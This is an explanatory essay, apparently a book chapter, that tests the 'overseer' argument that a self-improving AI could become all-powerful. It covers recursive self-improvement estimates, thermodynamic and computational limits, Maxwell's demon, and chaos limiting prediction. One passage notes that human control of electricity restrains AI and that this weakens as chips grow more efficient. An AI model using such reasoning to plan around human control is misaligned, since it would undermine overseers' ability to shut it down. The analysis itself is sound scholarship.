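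The share of work that AI leads doesn't measure how fast research is going. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that one part of the remaining work, human code review, has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic because Claude produces so much code to check.

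OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours rose from 13% in March 2026 to 35% in October. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code for running finished models. OpenAI says humans are still central to the work.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI alone would be enough to make AI progress accelerate, even if the number of human researchers and the computing power for training stayed the same. For this to happen, a new model one point better than the last on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive.

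To reach the threshold, the product of three quantities must exceed 1. From past trends, the paper estimates that a 1% increase in research effort makes AI software about 1% more efficient, so the first quantity is about 1. It also estimates that each 1% gain in efficiency raises the index by about 0.065 points, which enters the calculation as 6.5. The third quantity is the extra research effort that one more point of ability provides, and it must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15.

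Cunningham and colleagues estimate that engineers' productivity rises by about 9% for each point a model gains in score. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. Anthropic's staff have since said in a survey that Claude makes them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's figure is very likely too high, and METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and framing. But Cunningham and colleagues also think the self-improvement loop is getting stronger, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

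A loop below the threshold can still greatly speed up progress. At 9% a point, each gain in efficiency leads to another about 0.6 times as large, so the total is 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + …, or about 2.5 times the original gain. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a similar ratio, which it calls a reproduction number, as in the study of epidemics. When this number is above 1, improvements amplify themselves from one system to the next. The paper adds that progress can be rapid without the number passing 1, and that a system can pass 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate.

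METR published newer evidence on 5 November 2026, after an 11-week study in which it had access to confidential research and unreleased models. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, with considerable uncertainty, and found no convincing evidence of major bottlenecks over the next year. It also judged that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own.

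Outsiders cannot fully check this estimate. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that Anthropic commissioned the study shortly before offering its shares to the public, and that Anthropic removed the evidence METR had found most useful. Anthropic said it did so because the evidence might help competitors.

If the estimate is right, it matters to anyone worried about how quickly AI is advancing, but it only weakly supports the claim that AI's abilities will have no ceiling. A steady 1.9-fold increase in pace raises k in Ord's equation and leaves r unchanged. Ord stresses that this kind of change can also be dangerous, since a tenfold increase would fit a decade of progress into each year.

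The loop could also strengthen for a while and then weaken. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt" and expect it where AI speeds up some parts of the work but not others. Suppose training a model requires two processes that use equal amounts of computing power. If AI cut the computing power needed for one of them to almost nothing, training would become about twice as efficient, and further work on that process would add almost nothing. Shortages of computing power or data could also slow the loop. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey of experiments, found that some systems can improve the way they make later improvements, but only in limited settings. The experiments do not yet establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement.

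## Could advanced technology get round thermodynamics and other physical limits?

The second premise of the overseer argument is that a self-improving AI will develop technology that no physical obstacle can stop. Many obstacles that once looked like physical limits were gaps in engineering. Nobody could fly across the Atlantic in 1900, but no law of nature prevented it, and better engines and wings made it possible. A machine that makes energy from nothing is different, because the laws of physics rule it out however good its parts are.

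Proposals for getting round the laws of physics either obey the laws and lessen their practical effects, rely on a loophole that does not exist, or require the laws to be wrong.

### Energy, entropy and the speed of light

*Conservation of energy* means that the total energy of an isolated system never changes. Energy can move or change form, but a machine that does work has to get its energy from somewhere. Lifting an injured woman who weighs 70 kilograms out of a ten-metre pit takes about 7,000 joules, whether a firefighter or an overseer does it. Mass is also a form of energy, and one kilogram is equivalent to about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, enough to supply a gigawatt (roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor) for almost three years.

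Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements of a system's particles look the same from outside. Under the *second law of thermodynamics*, the entropy of an isolated system almost never falls, which is why heat flows by itself from hot things to cold ones but not back. If 1,000 joules pass from a body at 400 kelvin to one at 300 kelvin, about room temperature, the hot body loses 1,000/400 = 2.5 units of entropy and the cold one gains 1,000/300 = 3.3, so the total rises.

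This is mostly a matter of counting. If a box holds 100 gas molecules, each equally likely to be in the left or right half, the chance of finding them all on the left is one in 2¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10³⁰. Someone who reshuffled the molecules and looked a billion times a second would wait about 40 trillion years on average. For the roughly 2.4 × 10²² molecules in a litre of air, the chance is one in a number with about seven billion trillion digits.

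Nothing that carries energy or information can travel faster than light, which limits how fast a large computer can think. Scharf and Witkowski (2023), in *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone From the Bottom Up with Computational Zones*, mention a computer built around a star as an extreme case. If it were as wide as the Earth's orbit, a message would take more than 16 minutes to cross it. A compact computer would respond faster but would have less surface for losing heat.

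### What erasing a bit costs

Better engineering can reduce most sources of heat in a computer, but in 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer identified one it can't remove, which is the erasure of information. Erasing a bit sets it to 0, whether it held 0 or 1 before. But the laws of motion never merge two states of the world into one, so the difference between them must remain somewhere. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, explains that if the difference goes into another bit, the computer has only moved the information. Otherwise it ends up in the microscopic motion of molecules, usually as heat.

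The *Landauer limit* is the least heat that erasing one bit must release:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature of the surroundings. At 300 kelvin, the limit is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. A computer that runs on a gigawatt can therefore erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁹ bits a second at that temperature, whatever its design.

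Refrigerating the computer would not help. Each erasure at 3 kelvin would release a hundredth as much heat as at 300 kelvin, but even a perfect refrigerator would use all the energy saved to pump that heat into a room at 300 kelvin. A computer in deep space could release heat at 3 kelvin without a refrigerator, but surfaces that cold radiate so weakly that getting rid of a gigawatt of heat would take a radiator with a larger area than the Earth.

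A computer that erases information has to export entropy, but not necessarily as heat. The IBM physicist Bennett (2011) points out in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* that it can instead disorder something else in its environment.

Nobody tested the limit directly for half a century, until Bérut, Arakelyan and colleagues (2012) did so in *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle linking information and thermodynamics*. They used a glass bead two thousandths of a millimetre wide, held in water by a laser that switched rapidly between two points. The bead could rest at either point, left for 0 and right for 1. To erase the bit, the team weakened the laser, which lowered the barrier between the points. They then moved the container so that the water dragged the bead to the right, and raised the barrier again. The bead finished on the right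 in up to about 95% of attempts, wherever it had started.

The team filmed the bead, calculated the heat from its movements and averaged it over typically more than 600 cycles. As they slowed the process down, the average heat fell towards the Landauer limit and levelled off there. Single runs sometimes released less, because the water molecules that jostle the bead occasionally push it in the right direction. The limit applies to the average, so these runs don't break it. The minimum is also lower when erasure sometimes fails. If it works 95% of the time, the minimum is about 71% of the Landauer limit.

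The experiment tested a principle but did not demonstrate an efficient computer, since its laser beam carried roughly 10²⁰ times as much energy as the heat the team was measuring. *Experimental verification* reported the first such test, according to *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (2025). *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure* (2026) cites later tests on magnetic memory bits and on a single atom. Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation*, add that practical methods of erasure still give off far more heat than the limit requires.

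### The most powerful kilogram

In 2000, Lloyd asked how powerful a one-kilogram, one-litre computer could be if only the laws of physics limited it.

A computer's energy limits its speed. According to the *Margolus–Levitin theorem*, a quantum system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E of time to change into a clearly distinguishable state, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. A computer can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second. If a one-kilogram computer used all the energy in its mass for computing, the limit would be 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Dividing the energy among more processors would not raise the total number of operations, because each processor would run proportionately slower.

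Bremermann's limit, an older figure, is about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second per kilogram. Lloyd reports that critics accused Bremermann of misinterpreting the relation between energy and time in quantum theory, but Bremermann's figure is a quarter of Lloyd's, a small difference on this scale.

The *Bekenstein bound* limits memory. A region of radius R containing energy E can hold at most 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits, where c is the speed of light. For a kilogram within a radius of five centimetres, that is about 10⁴² bits. Lloyd estimated only 2 × 10³¹ bits for his computer, because he assumed its energy takes the form of hot radiation. Only a black hole reaches the bound, and a one-kilogram black hole is so small that it could hold fewer bits than the radiation.

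The table compares Lloyd's figures with rough ones for a leading AI chip today.

| Computer | Operations a second | Bits of memory |
|---|---|---|
| AI chip | 10¹⁶ | 10¹² |
| One kilogram of ordinary matter | 10⁴⁰ | 10²⁵ |
| One kilogram converted to radiation | 5 × 10⁵⁰ | 2 × 10³¹ |
| One-kilogram black hole | 5 × 10⁵⁰ | 4 × 10¹⁶ |

The chip's operations are sums, which take many elementary steps. Even if each sum counts as a thousand steps, the radiation computer is more than 10³¹ times as fast.

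It is also almost certainly impossible to build. Its memory would be a plasma at nearly 600 million degrees, which Lloyd compared to a thermonuclear explosion. To avoid overheating, it would have to make fewer than one error in ten billion operations. Even then, correcting the errors would require 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the output of the Sun. The black hole would evaporate in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds.

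Lloyd thought the computer made of ordinary matter less far-fetched. It would store one bit on each atomic nucleus, which experimenters had already done with a handful of atoms. But getting information in and out would be a problem. Reading a memory of only 10²³ bits one at a time, at a trillion bits a second, would take thousands of years.

These limits leave room for vastly faster computers. A computer with a trillionth of a trillionth of the radiation computer's speed would still be about 50 million times as fast as the chip. Yampolskiy therefore had good reason to tell Walsh that the physical limits may be too distant for anyone to notice, at least for raw computing speed.

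### Computing without erasing

Many ordinary operations erase information as a side effect. An AND gate takes two bits and gives 1 if both are 1, and 0 otherwise. If the output is 0, the inputs could have been 00, 01 or 10, and there is no way to tell which from the output. The mathematician John von Neumann speculated that every logical operation must dissipate at least kT ln 2 of energy. Lloyd explains that this was wrong, because the minimum applies only to operations that lose information.

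A gate that keeps its inputs can avoid this energy loss. The Toffoli gate takes three bits, passes the first two through unchanged and flips the third if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends up with the answer an AND gate would give. Applying the gate a second time restores the original bits, so no information has been lost.

In 1973, Bennett showed that any computation can run in this reversible way:

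1. The computer runs the program and keeps every intermediate result.
2. It copies the answer into blank memory.
3. It runs the program backwards, which turns all the intermediate results back into blank memory.

Suppose an ordinary program would erase a trillion bits to compute a 1,000-bit answer. The reversible version has to use energy only for the memory that holds the answer, so the minimum energy it needs is a billion times lower.

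Some designs for such computers work like colliding billiard balls. In theory, they could run at a steady speed without giving off heat, but only if completely isolated from outside disturbance. In other designs, molecules drift through the steps of a calculation, and the heat they give off approaches zero only as their speed does. Bennett notes that living cells come close to this when they copy DNA into RNA.

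No real computer could avoid dissipating energy altogether, because it needs a supply of blank memory and erases information when it corrects errors. If one step in 10¹⁵ goes wrong and each correction erases one bit, a gigawatt at room temperature allows at most about 3.5 × 10⁴⁴ steps a second. Bennett thought the theory of how much energy error correction needs was in its infancy, so the practical limit may be much lower.

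Reversible computing is the best answer supporters have, since it removes most of an energy requirement that many experts had thought unavoidable. But it reduces only the energy needed for computation. An overseer that planned the rescue from the pit without erasing any bits would still need 7,000 joules to lift the woman out.

### Waiting for a colder universe

The Landauer limit is proportional to temperature, so a joule can erase more bits in a colder place. Space is now at about 3 kelvin and cools as the universe expands. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) suggested, as a possible explanation for why humans have never seen any aliens, that advanced civilizations may have gathered their resources early and then gone dormant until the universe gets colder. They call this *aestivation*, the word for sleeping through a hot season.

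A civilization that waited for space to cool could perform about 10³⁰ times as many computations with the same energy. The gain is limited because an expanding universe like ours has a faint radiation that never fades. After about 1.4 trillion years, the temperature of space would settle at 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. Sandberg and his co-authors concluded that erasing a bit will always use up some resource, and that a civilization with finite resources can perform only a finite number of erasures.

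Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, replied that a civilization does not need to wait. The original argument assumes that a computer must release its entropy into the background radiation of space. But the universe is full of hot and cold objects that have not yet reached the same temperature, and these can absorb entropy now. A civilization that uses them gives up nothing later, provided it keeps the entropy in matter it controls.

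Waiting would begin to help only after the civilization had taken control of all the matter within reach and used up every such difference. If all its matter had reached one temperature, then by the reply's formula it could perform about 150 times as many erasures by waiting until space was 1,000 times colder than that matter, rather than 10 times colder.

The reply's argument about thermodynamics is convincing, and Sandberg confirmed that the reply summarized his own argument fairly. But the original paper did not give a complete model, so Bennett and colleagues had to build one. They warn that their model leaves out features of an expanding universe that might undermine both sides' conclusions.

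The dispute makes little difference to an overseer, which could not wait a trillion years to help someone who is drowning now. Both sides also assume that the laws of physics hold.

### Maxwell's demon

The best-known supposed loophole in the second law is a thought experiment by the physicist James Clerk Maxwell. In 1867, he imagined two containers of gas at the same temperature, with a small hole between them. A tiny being watches the molecules and opens the hole only to let fast ones through in one direction and slow ones in the other. One container gets hotter and the other colder, although nobody has done any work on the gas, and an engine could then run on the temperature difference.

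*Maxwell's Demon* (Kastner, 2025) quotes the letter in which Maxwell described this being and added that people cannot do what it does, "not being clever enough". Supporters of the overseer argument could cite this remark in their favour, because a superintelligence presumably would be clever enough.

The physicist Leo Szilard devised a simpler version in 1929, with a single molecule in a box. One cycle runs as follows:

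1. The demon slides a partition into the middle of the box, trapping the molecule on one side.
2. It looks to see which side the molecule is on and stores "left" or "right" in a one-bit memory.
3. It lets the molecule push the partition towards the empty side and uses the push to lift a weight. The molecule takes in heat from the surroundings, and at 300 kelvin the demon gains up to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.
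4. It removes the partition. The box is now as it was at the start, but the memory still holds "left" or "right".
5. It resets the memory so that it can begin again. This costs at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is everything it gained.

A more intelligent version of Maxwell's demon could waste less energy in each step, but at best it would recover only as much energy as it used.

The demon could put off erasing its memory by using a fresh piece in every cycle. With a terabyte of blank memory, it would gain about 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ joules, enough to lift a mosquito by a millimetre, before the memory was full. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, count blank memory as a resource for this reason. Leaving out the energy needed to prepare it can make a computer look far more efficient than it is.

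The philosophers John Earman and John Norton proposed a cleverer way to reset the demon's memory without erasing information. They gave the demon two programs, one for each side. The "right" program runs only when the memory holds "right", so it can change that known value back to "left" without erasing anything. The "left" program can leave the memory alone. Bennett replied that both programs must then return to the same first instruction, where the machine has no record of which program it just ran. Merging the two paths therefore loses one bit of information, as erasing the memory would.

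Earman and Norton also had a stronger objection. If the demon obeys the second law, it must fail, and we don't need Landauer's principle to show that. If it doesn't obey the second law, no principle about information will stop it. Bennett accepted that the objection had some merit, but defended the principle as a way of explaining which step must release heat. So the story of the demon's memory cannot prove the second law by itself. The bead experiment is better evidence, because it measured the heat released by erasure.

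Physicists and philosophers still disagree about which of the demon's steps produces enough entropy to save the second law. Kastner argues that it is measuring the molecule. In the physics of Maxwell's time, every molecule had an exact position and speed that people simply did not know, so a better-informed being might have got round the law. According to quantum theory, the uncertainty belongs to the molecule itself, so even a perfect observer could not remove it.

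She also discusses the opposite view, held by the philosophers Meir Hemmo and Orly Shenker, that a working demon is compatible with physics. If they are right, this would be the most valuable loophole an overseer could find. But nobody has built a demon that produces more energy than it uses over a full cycle. Experimenters have made tiny engines of Szilard's type, but the equipment that tracks the particle uses far more energy than the engine produces.

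### The case for new physics

Supporters can also argue that the laws of physics may be wrong. Newton's theory of gravity passed tests for two centuries before Einstein replaced it. In 1862, Lord Kelvin calculated that the Sun had probably shone for less than 100 million years. His figure was too low by a factor of at least 46 because he didn't know about nuclear energy. Supposed limits on computing have failed too. Bennett names von Neumann, Léon Brillouin and Dennis Gabor among the eminent scientists who believed that handling information required a minimum amount of energy, a limit he considers imaginary.

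Present physics is incomplete. No accepted theory combines gravity with quantum mechanics, and nobody knows what dark matter is made of. A superintelligence could check every calculation, design better experiments and notice errors that generations of people have missed. In 1850, a careful list of possible energy sources would have omitted the atomic nucleus, and today's list may have an equally large gap.

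This is a good reason not to be certain about any physical limit, but a much weaker reason to expect a particular limit to be wrong. An AI can discover an error only where there is one, as the earlier calculation about feasibility showed.

When a new theory replaces a well-tested one, it has to agree with the old theory's successful predictions. At the speed of an airliner, Einstein's and Newton's formulas for kinetic energy give results that differ by less than one part in a trillion. Any future theory will have to reproduce the countless measurements in which energy balanced and heat flowed from hot to cold. It could differ greatly only in conditions nobody has tested well, such as the inside of a black hole. Most of the harm an overseer would want to prevent happens at ordinary temperatures and speeds.

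Kelvin had missed a source of energy, but its discovery did not overturn conservation of energy, since the Sun loses mass as it gives off light. His mistake therefore helps supporters less than it seems to. An AI might well find new sources of energy too, which would increase its resources and so its physically bounded power, but would not bring it closer to strict omnipotence.

New theories can also reveal limits. Newton's laws set no maximum speed for a spaceship or a computer. Relativity added the speed limit for spaceships, and quantum mechanics added the Margolus–Levitin limit for computers. If new physics brings more surprises, some of them will probably be further limits.

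The second law would be especially hard to overturn because it depends so little on what matter is made of. Rudolf Clausius stated a version of it in 1850, when many scientists still doubted that atoms existed, and it has survived relativity and quantum mechanics. It depends on disordered arrangements far outnumbering ordered ones, and on laws of motion that never turn two different states into the same one. These conditions could also hold for undiscovered particles.

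The second law of thermodynamics has gaps in its foundations. In 1876, Josef Loschmidt pointed out that if every molecule in a gas reversed its velocity, the gas would retrace its steps and its entropy would fall. Newton's laws allow this, so they are not enough on their own to prove that entropy rises. Ludwig Boltzmann's proof added the assumption that molecules move randomly, which Kastner thinks only quantum theory can justify. Most explanations also assume that the universe began with very low entropy, and nobody knows why it did.

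These are gaps in the explanation, which the measurements don't depend on. Loschmidt's reversal would also be of little use to an AI. To run a litre of air backwards, the AI would have to track and precisely control about 10²² molecules, and it would then face the demon's problem of clearing its memory.

### How firm is each limit?

Conservation of energy has an exception, or at least an unsettled case, in the expansion of the universe. Physicists derive the law from the fact that the laws of nature are the same at all times. In an expanding universe, space changes with time, so the derivation no longer works for the universe as a whole. The wavelength of the cosmic background radiation has stretched about 1,100-fold since the radiation first travelled freely, and the energy of each photon has fallen by the same factor. Physicists do not agree on where that energy went, and many would say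 that the total energy of the universe has no clear definition.

The total amount of dark energy, which accelerates the universe's expansion, may increase as space grows. But nobody knows a practical way to draw power from dark energy or the expansion, and their effects are far too small to notice inside a laboratory or a city.

The table ranks the limits, with the firmest first, by how much would have to be wrong for each one to fail.

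| Limit | What would have to be wrong |
|---|---|
| Second law, for large numbers of particles | The counting argument and the whole record of engines, chemistry and heat flow |
| Conservation of energy, except across the universe as a whole | Nearly every precise experiment in physics |
| Speed of light, for signals | Relativity, which particle accelerators and satellite navigation confirm every day |
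| Landauer limit | The second law or the rule that states never merge, as well as the direct tests since 2012 |
| Margolus–Levitin limit | The basic equations of quantum mechanics |
| Bekenstein bound | Theories of gravity and black holes that nobody has tested directly |

This ranking is a matter of judgement. The Landauer limit could be ranked higher, since a Maxwell's demon that erased its memory without giving off heat could violate the second law. Bremermann's limit does not need its own place in the ranking, because the Margolus–Levitin theorem gives a similar figure with a stronger justification.

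Breaking the limits at the bottom of the table would help an AI least. If the Bekenstein bound turned out to be wrong, an AI might fit more memory into a kilogram, but it would still need energy for every rescue and could not reach anyone faster than light. Strict omnipotence would require every limit in the table to fail.

### Does thermodynamics make AI safe?

Some people make the opposite mistake of arguing that thermodynamics will stop AI from ever becoming dangerous, because thinking uses energy and produces entropy. In one version, an AI with an extreme goal would produce disorder faster than it gained useful information, so it would break down before it could threaten anyone.

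The human brain is a counterexample to the general claim, because it runs on only about 20 watts, according to Takahashi and Hayashi. Physics therefore permits human-level intelligence on very little power. Dictators have done terrible harm with brains that used no more power than anyone else's. A gigawatt could run 50 million machines as efficient as a brain.

The physical limits would allow far more than that. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, estimates that the brain makes about 10¹⁶ calculations a second, though any such figure is very uncertain. He puts the minimum heat for one low-precision calculation at about 10⁻¹⁸ joules, a generous allowance, since that is enough energy to erase about 350 bits. On these figures, a computer at the limit could do as many calculations as a brain on a hundredth of a watt, and a gigawatt could run 100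 billion such computers. Takahashi concludes that physical law does not prevent an ordinary commercial device from computing as much as a brain.

Current chips use far more energy than the limit requires. Takahashi gives about 10⁻¹⁷ joules for a single switching operation and calls this 10,000 times the Landauer limit, although by his own numbers it is about 3,500 times. A complete calculation takes many switching operations and also requires moving data. A chip that uses a kilowatt to perform 10¹⁶ calculations a second uses 10⁻¹³ joules for each, about 100,000 times Takahashi's minimum.

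Engineers may never close most of the gap between current chips and the Landauer limit. In 2012, Bérut and colleagues cited predictions that chips would reach the limit within a couple of decades, and in 2026 Takahashi and Hayashi still described it as far beyond current hardware. But thermodynamics does allow large improvements.

The breakdown argument misapplies the second law, which forbids a fall in entropy only in an isolated system. A computer can keep its own memory in order by giving off heat, just as a refrigerator stays cold by warming the kitchen. The minimum energy a computation needs depends on how many bits it erases and at what temperature, whatever its goal, and planning a massacre need not erase more bits than planning a vaccination campaign.

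Energy does restrict AI in practice. Takahashi expects that far exceeding human performance on conventional computers would take a lot of energy, and power stations are hard to hide and fairly easy to switch off. This limit protects people only while they control the electricity supply, and it would weaken as chips became more efficient. An AI that could think as well as a person on 20 watts could run for hours on a laptop battery.

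## Could an overseer foresee and prevent every harm?

The fifth premise of the overseer argument is that a well-meaning AI in control of the world can foresee and prevent every harm. But even an AI that reasons perfectly and has plenty of energy has to find out what is happening, and its information will always be slightly wrong and out of date.

In 1814, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the situation of every object at one instant, and could analyse all of that information. Nothing would be uncertain to it, and it would see the future as clearly as the past. Laplace thought astronomy gave people a faint idea of such an intellect, but that the human mind would always be infinitely far from it.

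In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, written for AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that even an AI with as much intelligence and computing power as physical law allows would be bad at some kinds of prediction. This agrees with Ord's remark that a perfect reasoner would not be omniscient. They therefore question whether, in a world as regular as Laplace believed, a clever enough AI could exploit that regularity to succeed at whatever it tried.

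Their argument relies on *chaos*. In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. Laplace's intellect knows the starting state exactly, but every real instrument gives a limited number of accurate digits. Calculations also involve rounding, and heat and quantum effects disturb everything at small scales. In most systems, an approximate measurement still gives an approximately correct forecast, but in a chaotic system the errors grow until the forecast is no better than a guess.

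### How far ahead can anyone see?

A simple formula gives the time for which a forecast of a chaotic system stays useful:

t ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Here δ is the error in the first measurement, and Δ is the largest error the forecaster can accept. The *Lyapunov exponent*, λ, is the rate at which errors grow, so an error of δ becomes δe^(λt) after time t.

Suppose errors grow tenfold a day, which makes λ about 2.3 per day. A forecaster wants to know a storm's position to within 100 kilometres. If her first measurement is wrong by a kilometre, her forecast is useful for two days. If she measures a thousand times more precisely, to within a metre, she gains three more days. Another thousandfold improvement, to within a millimetre, gains three more. To forecast 30 days ahead, she would have to locate the storm to within a distance ten billion times smaller than a proton.

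A superintelligence could design better instruments, which would reduce δ. But δ appears inside a logarithm, so even huge improvements in measurement would extend the forecast only a little. Thinking harder does not change λ, which is a property of the storm.

Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, works through a more familiar example. Three round disks, each with a radius R of 2 centimetres, stand at the corners of a triangle, with a gap L of 5 centimetres between any two. A ball bounces among them without friction. Consider two almost identical paths, a tiny distance d apart:

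1. The two paths meet the first disk at slightly different points, where the directions of its surface differ by an angle of at least d/R.
2. Bouncing doubles that angle, so the paths leave the disk at an angle of at least 2d/R to each other.
3. By the time they have crossed the gap to the next disk, they are at least 2Ld/R apart, which is 5d.

Each bounce therefore multiplies the uncertainty by at least five. If it starts at 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, it reaches 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so one possible path might hit the middle of a disk that another misses. Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict the ball's path for more than 12 bounces.

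He says that quantum mechanics rules out a more precise start, but this seems too strict for such a heavy object. By a rough calculation, the uncertainty principle would let someone place an 80-gram ball to within about 10⁻¹⁷ metres, which would add about ten bounces. The vibration of the atoms in the ball and the disks would probably spoil the prediction long before the uncertainty principle did. Even without the vibration, a start ten million times more precise would not make the game predictable for a whole minute.

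### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Weather is the best-studied case of chaos outside the laboratory. In *What is the predictability limit of midlatitude weather?* (2019), Zhang, Sun and colleagues used two of the most detailed physics-based models to test how far forecasts could improve. They put the current limit for useful forecasts at around 10 days. According to *Reply to "Comments on 'What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?'"* (2020), which answers two critics of their methods, a nearly perfect model and a tenfold reduction in the starting error would add at most five days.

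Kerry Emanuel, one of the researchers, said in Penn State's *Predictability limit* that nobody can predict the weather beyond some horizon, "even in principle". His claim is stronger than the formula implies. If errors always grow at the same rate, a precise enough measurement can extend the forecast as far as anyone likes.

Brisch and Kantz (2019), in *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems*, explain how the horizon could be fixed. Clouds change within minutes or hours, while areas of high and low pressure last for days. A small error therefore grows much faster than a large one, and each improvement in measurement gains less time than the one before. They fitted a curve to data from an American weather model, in which the horizon in days is

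t = (1 − E^0.63)/0.063

where E is the starting error as a fraction of the largest possible error. The table compares this with errors that grow at a constant rate, chosen to give the same result in the first row.

| Starting error (E) | Horizon with a constant growth rate | Horizon when small errors grow faster |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 12.2 days | 12.2 days |
| 1/100 | 24.3 days | 15.0 days |
| 1/1,000 | 36.5 days | 15.7 days |
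| 1/1,000,000 | 72.9 days | 15.9 days |

On this curve, no one could forecast 16 days ahead, even with a perfect instrument. The figure is rough because Brisch and Kantz read their data off a graph in a 2005 paper.

Work with AI weather models has since reopened the question. These models learn from decades of weather records instead of solving the equations of physics. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) used one of them, GraphCast, to make forecasts from 732 starting times in 2020. They compared each forecast with the weather that followed, then adjusted the starting conditions to make the forecast fit better. This reduced the average error at ten days by 86%. In a set of 61 forecasts adjusted using 32 days of later weather, useful skill lasted 27.5 days.

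Nobody could make such a forecast in real time, because the method requires knowing the weather in advance. Vonich and Hakim claimed only that starting conditions with this much predictive power exist. When they gave the adjusted conditions to a different AI model, Pangu-Weather, the improvement peaked at 21%, after four days, so some of the adjustments must have compensated for GraphCast's faults.

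Vonich and Hakim now say it is uncertain whether the 30-day result is evidence of a longer natural limit. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), they left the starting conditions alone and adjusted GraphCast itself, which reduced its errors almost as much as adjusting the starting conditions had. A close fit therefore doesn't show whether the starting conditions or the model was wrong. It may also come partly from overfitting, in which a model matches the accidents of one stretch of weather without learning anything general.

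*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that AI weather models also lack the mechanism that is supposed to impose the two-week limit, because tiny errors do not grow unusually fast in them. It traced this to training data that leave out small, fast processes. Pangu-Weather comes in versions that move forward in steps of 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. Small errors grew much faster in the 1-hour version than in the 24-hour version, and its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer AI models on forecasts from a single date and found that they also reproduce the rapid early growth of small errors poorly.

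An AI can evidently forecast large weather patterns very well while ignoring the details, so an overseer would not need to track every gust of wind. But even if errors don't grow quickly in a model, they may do so in the real atmosphere. The two-week limit is still the usual estimate, though the evidence for it is weaker than Emanuel's remark suggests. Even if the limit were a month, an overseer could not predict the day of next year's worst storm.

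The overseer could, however, estimate how many severe storms to expect in a decade. Heninger and Johnson point out that the statistics of simple chaotic systems are often predictable even when individual events are not. They add that this fails in systems whose typical behaviour changes unpredictably. Where the statistics are predictable, the overseer could use them to decide how high to build sea walls.

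### Steering instead of predicting

Many readers thought that Heninger and Johnson had set the wrong test. One commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* wrote that intelligence is about pushing the world towards the outcomes one wants, not "being a brain in a vat and predicting things". For example, people cope with weather mostly by preparing for whatever comes, and a good pinball player keeps the ball where it is easy to control.

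Heninger had described this strategy himself. Professional players catch the ball on a flipper, then aim it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers. They avoid the disks as much as they can.

Frequent correction makes this possible. Suppose again that errors grow tenfold a day, but the overseer measures the system every hour and pushes it back on course. An error then grows by only about 10% between corrections, and the overseer could keep the system on course for a century without ever predicting more than an hour ahead. Another commenter was right to say that no agent can control more than it can predict, but the agent only has to predict as far as its next correction.

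*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence*, a reply to the pinball argument, adds that if chaos prevented successful planning, it would prevent humans from planning too, yet they accomplish a great deal. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks chaos would keep an AI weak. The overseer claim is more demanding, because the overseer would have to prevent *every* harm, and even a pinball player who is excellent at avoiding the disks sometimes loses the ball.

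Some readers argued that chaos makes a system easier to control. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* reasoned that if a butterfly's wings can cause a hurricane, a flap at some other point must be able to stop one. Such a flap may well exist, but to choose it, the overseer would have to predict what each possible flap would do weeks later, and chaos prevents that kind of prediction. The overseer could wait until the hurricane was a day away, when prediction is easy, but stopping it would then take an enormous push.

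Steering therefore works when the overseer can observe the system constantly, correct errors before they grow too large, and exert enough force to change the system's course. It is easier when no one is working against the overseer.

### People who push back

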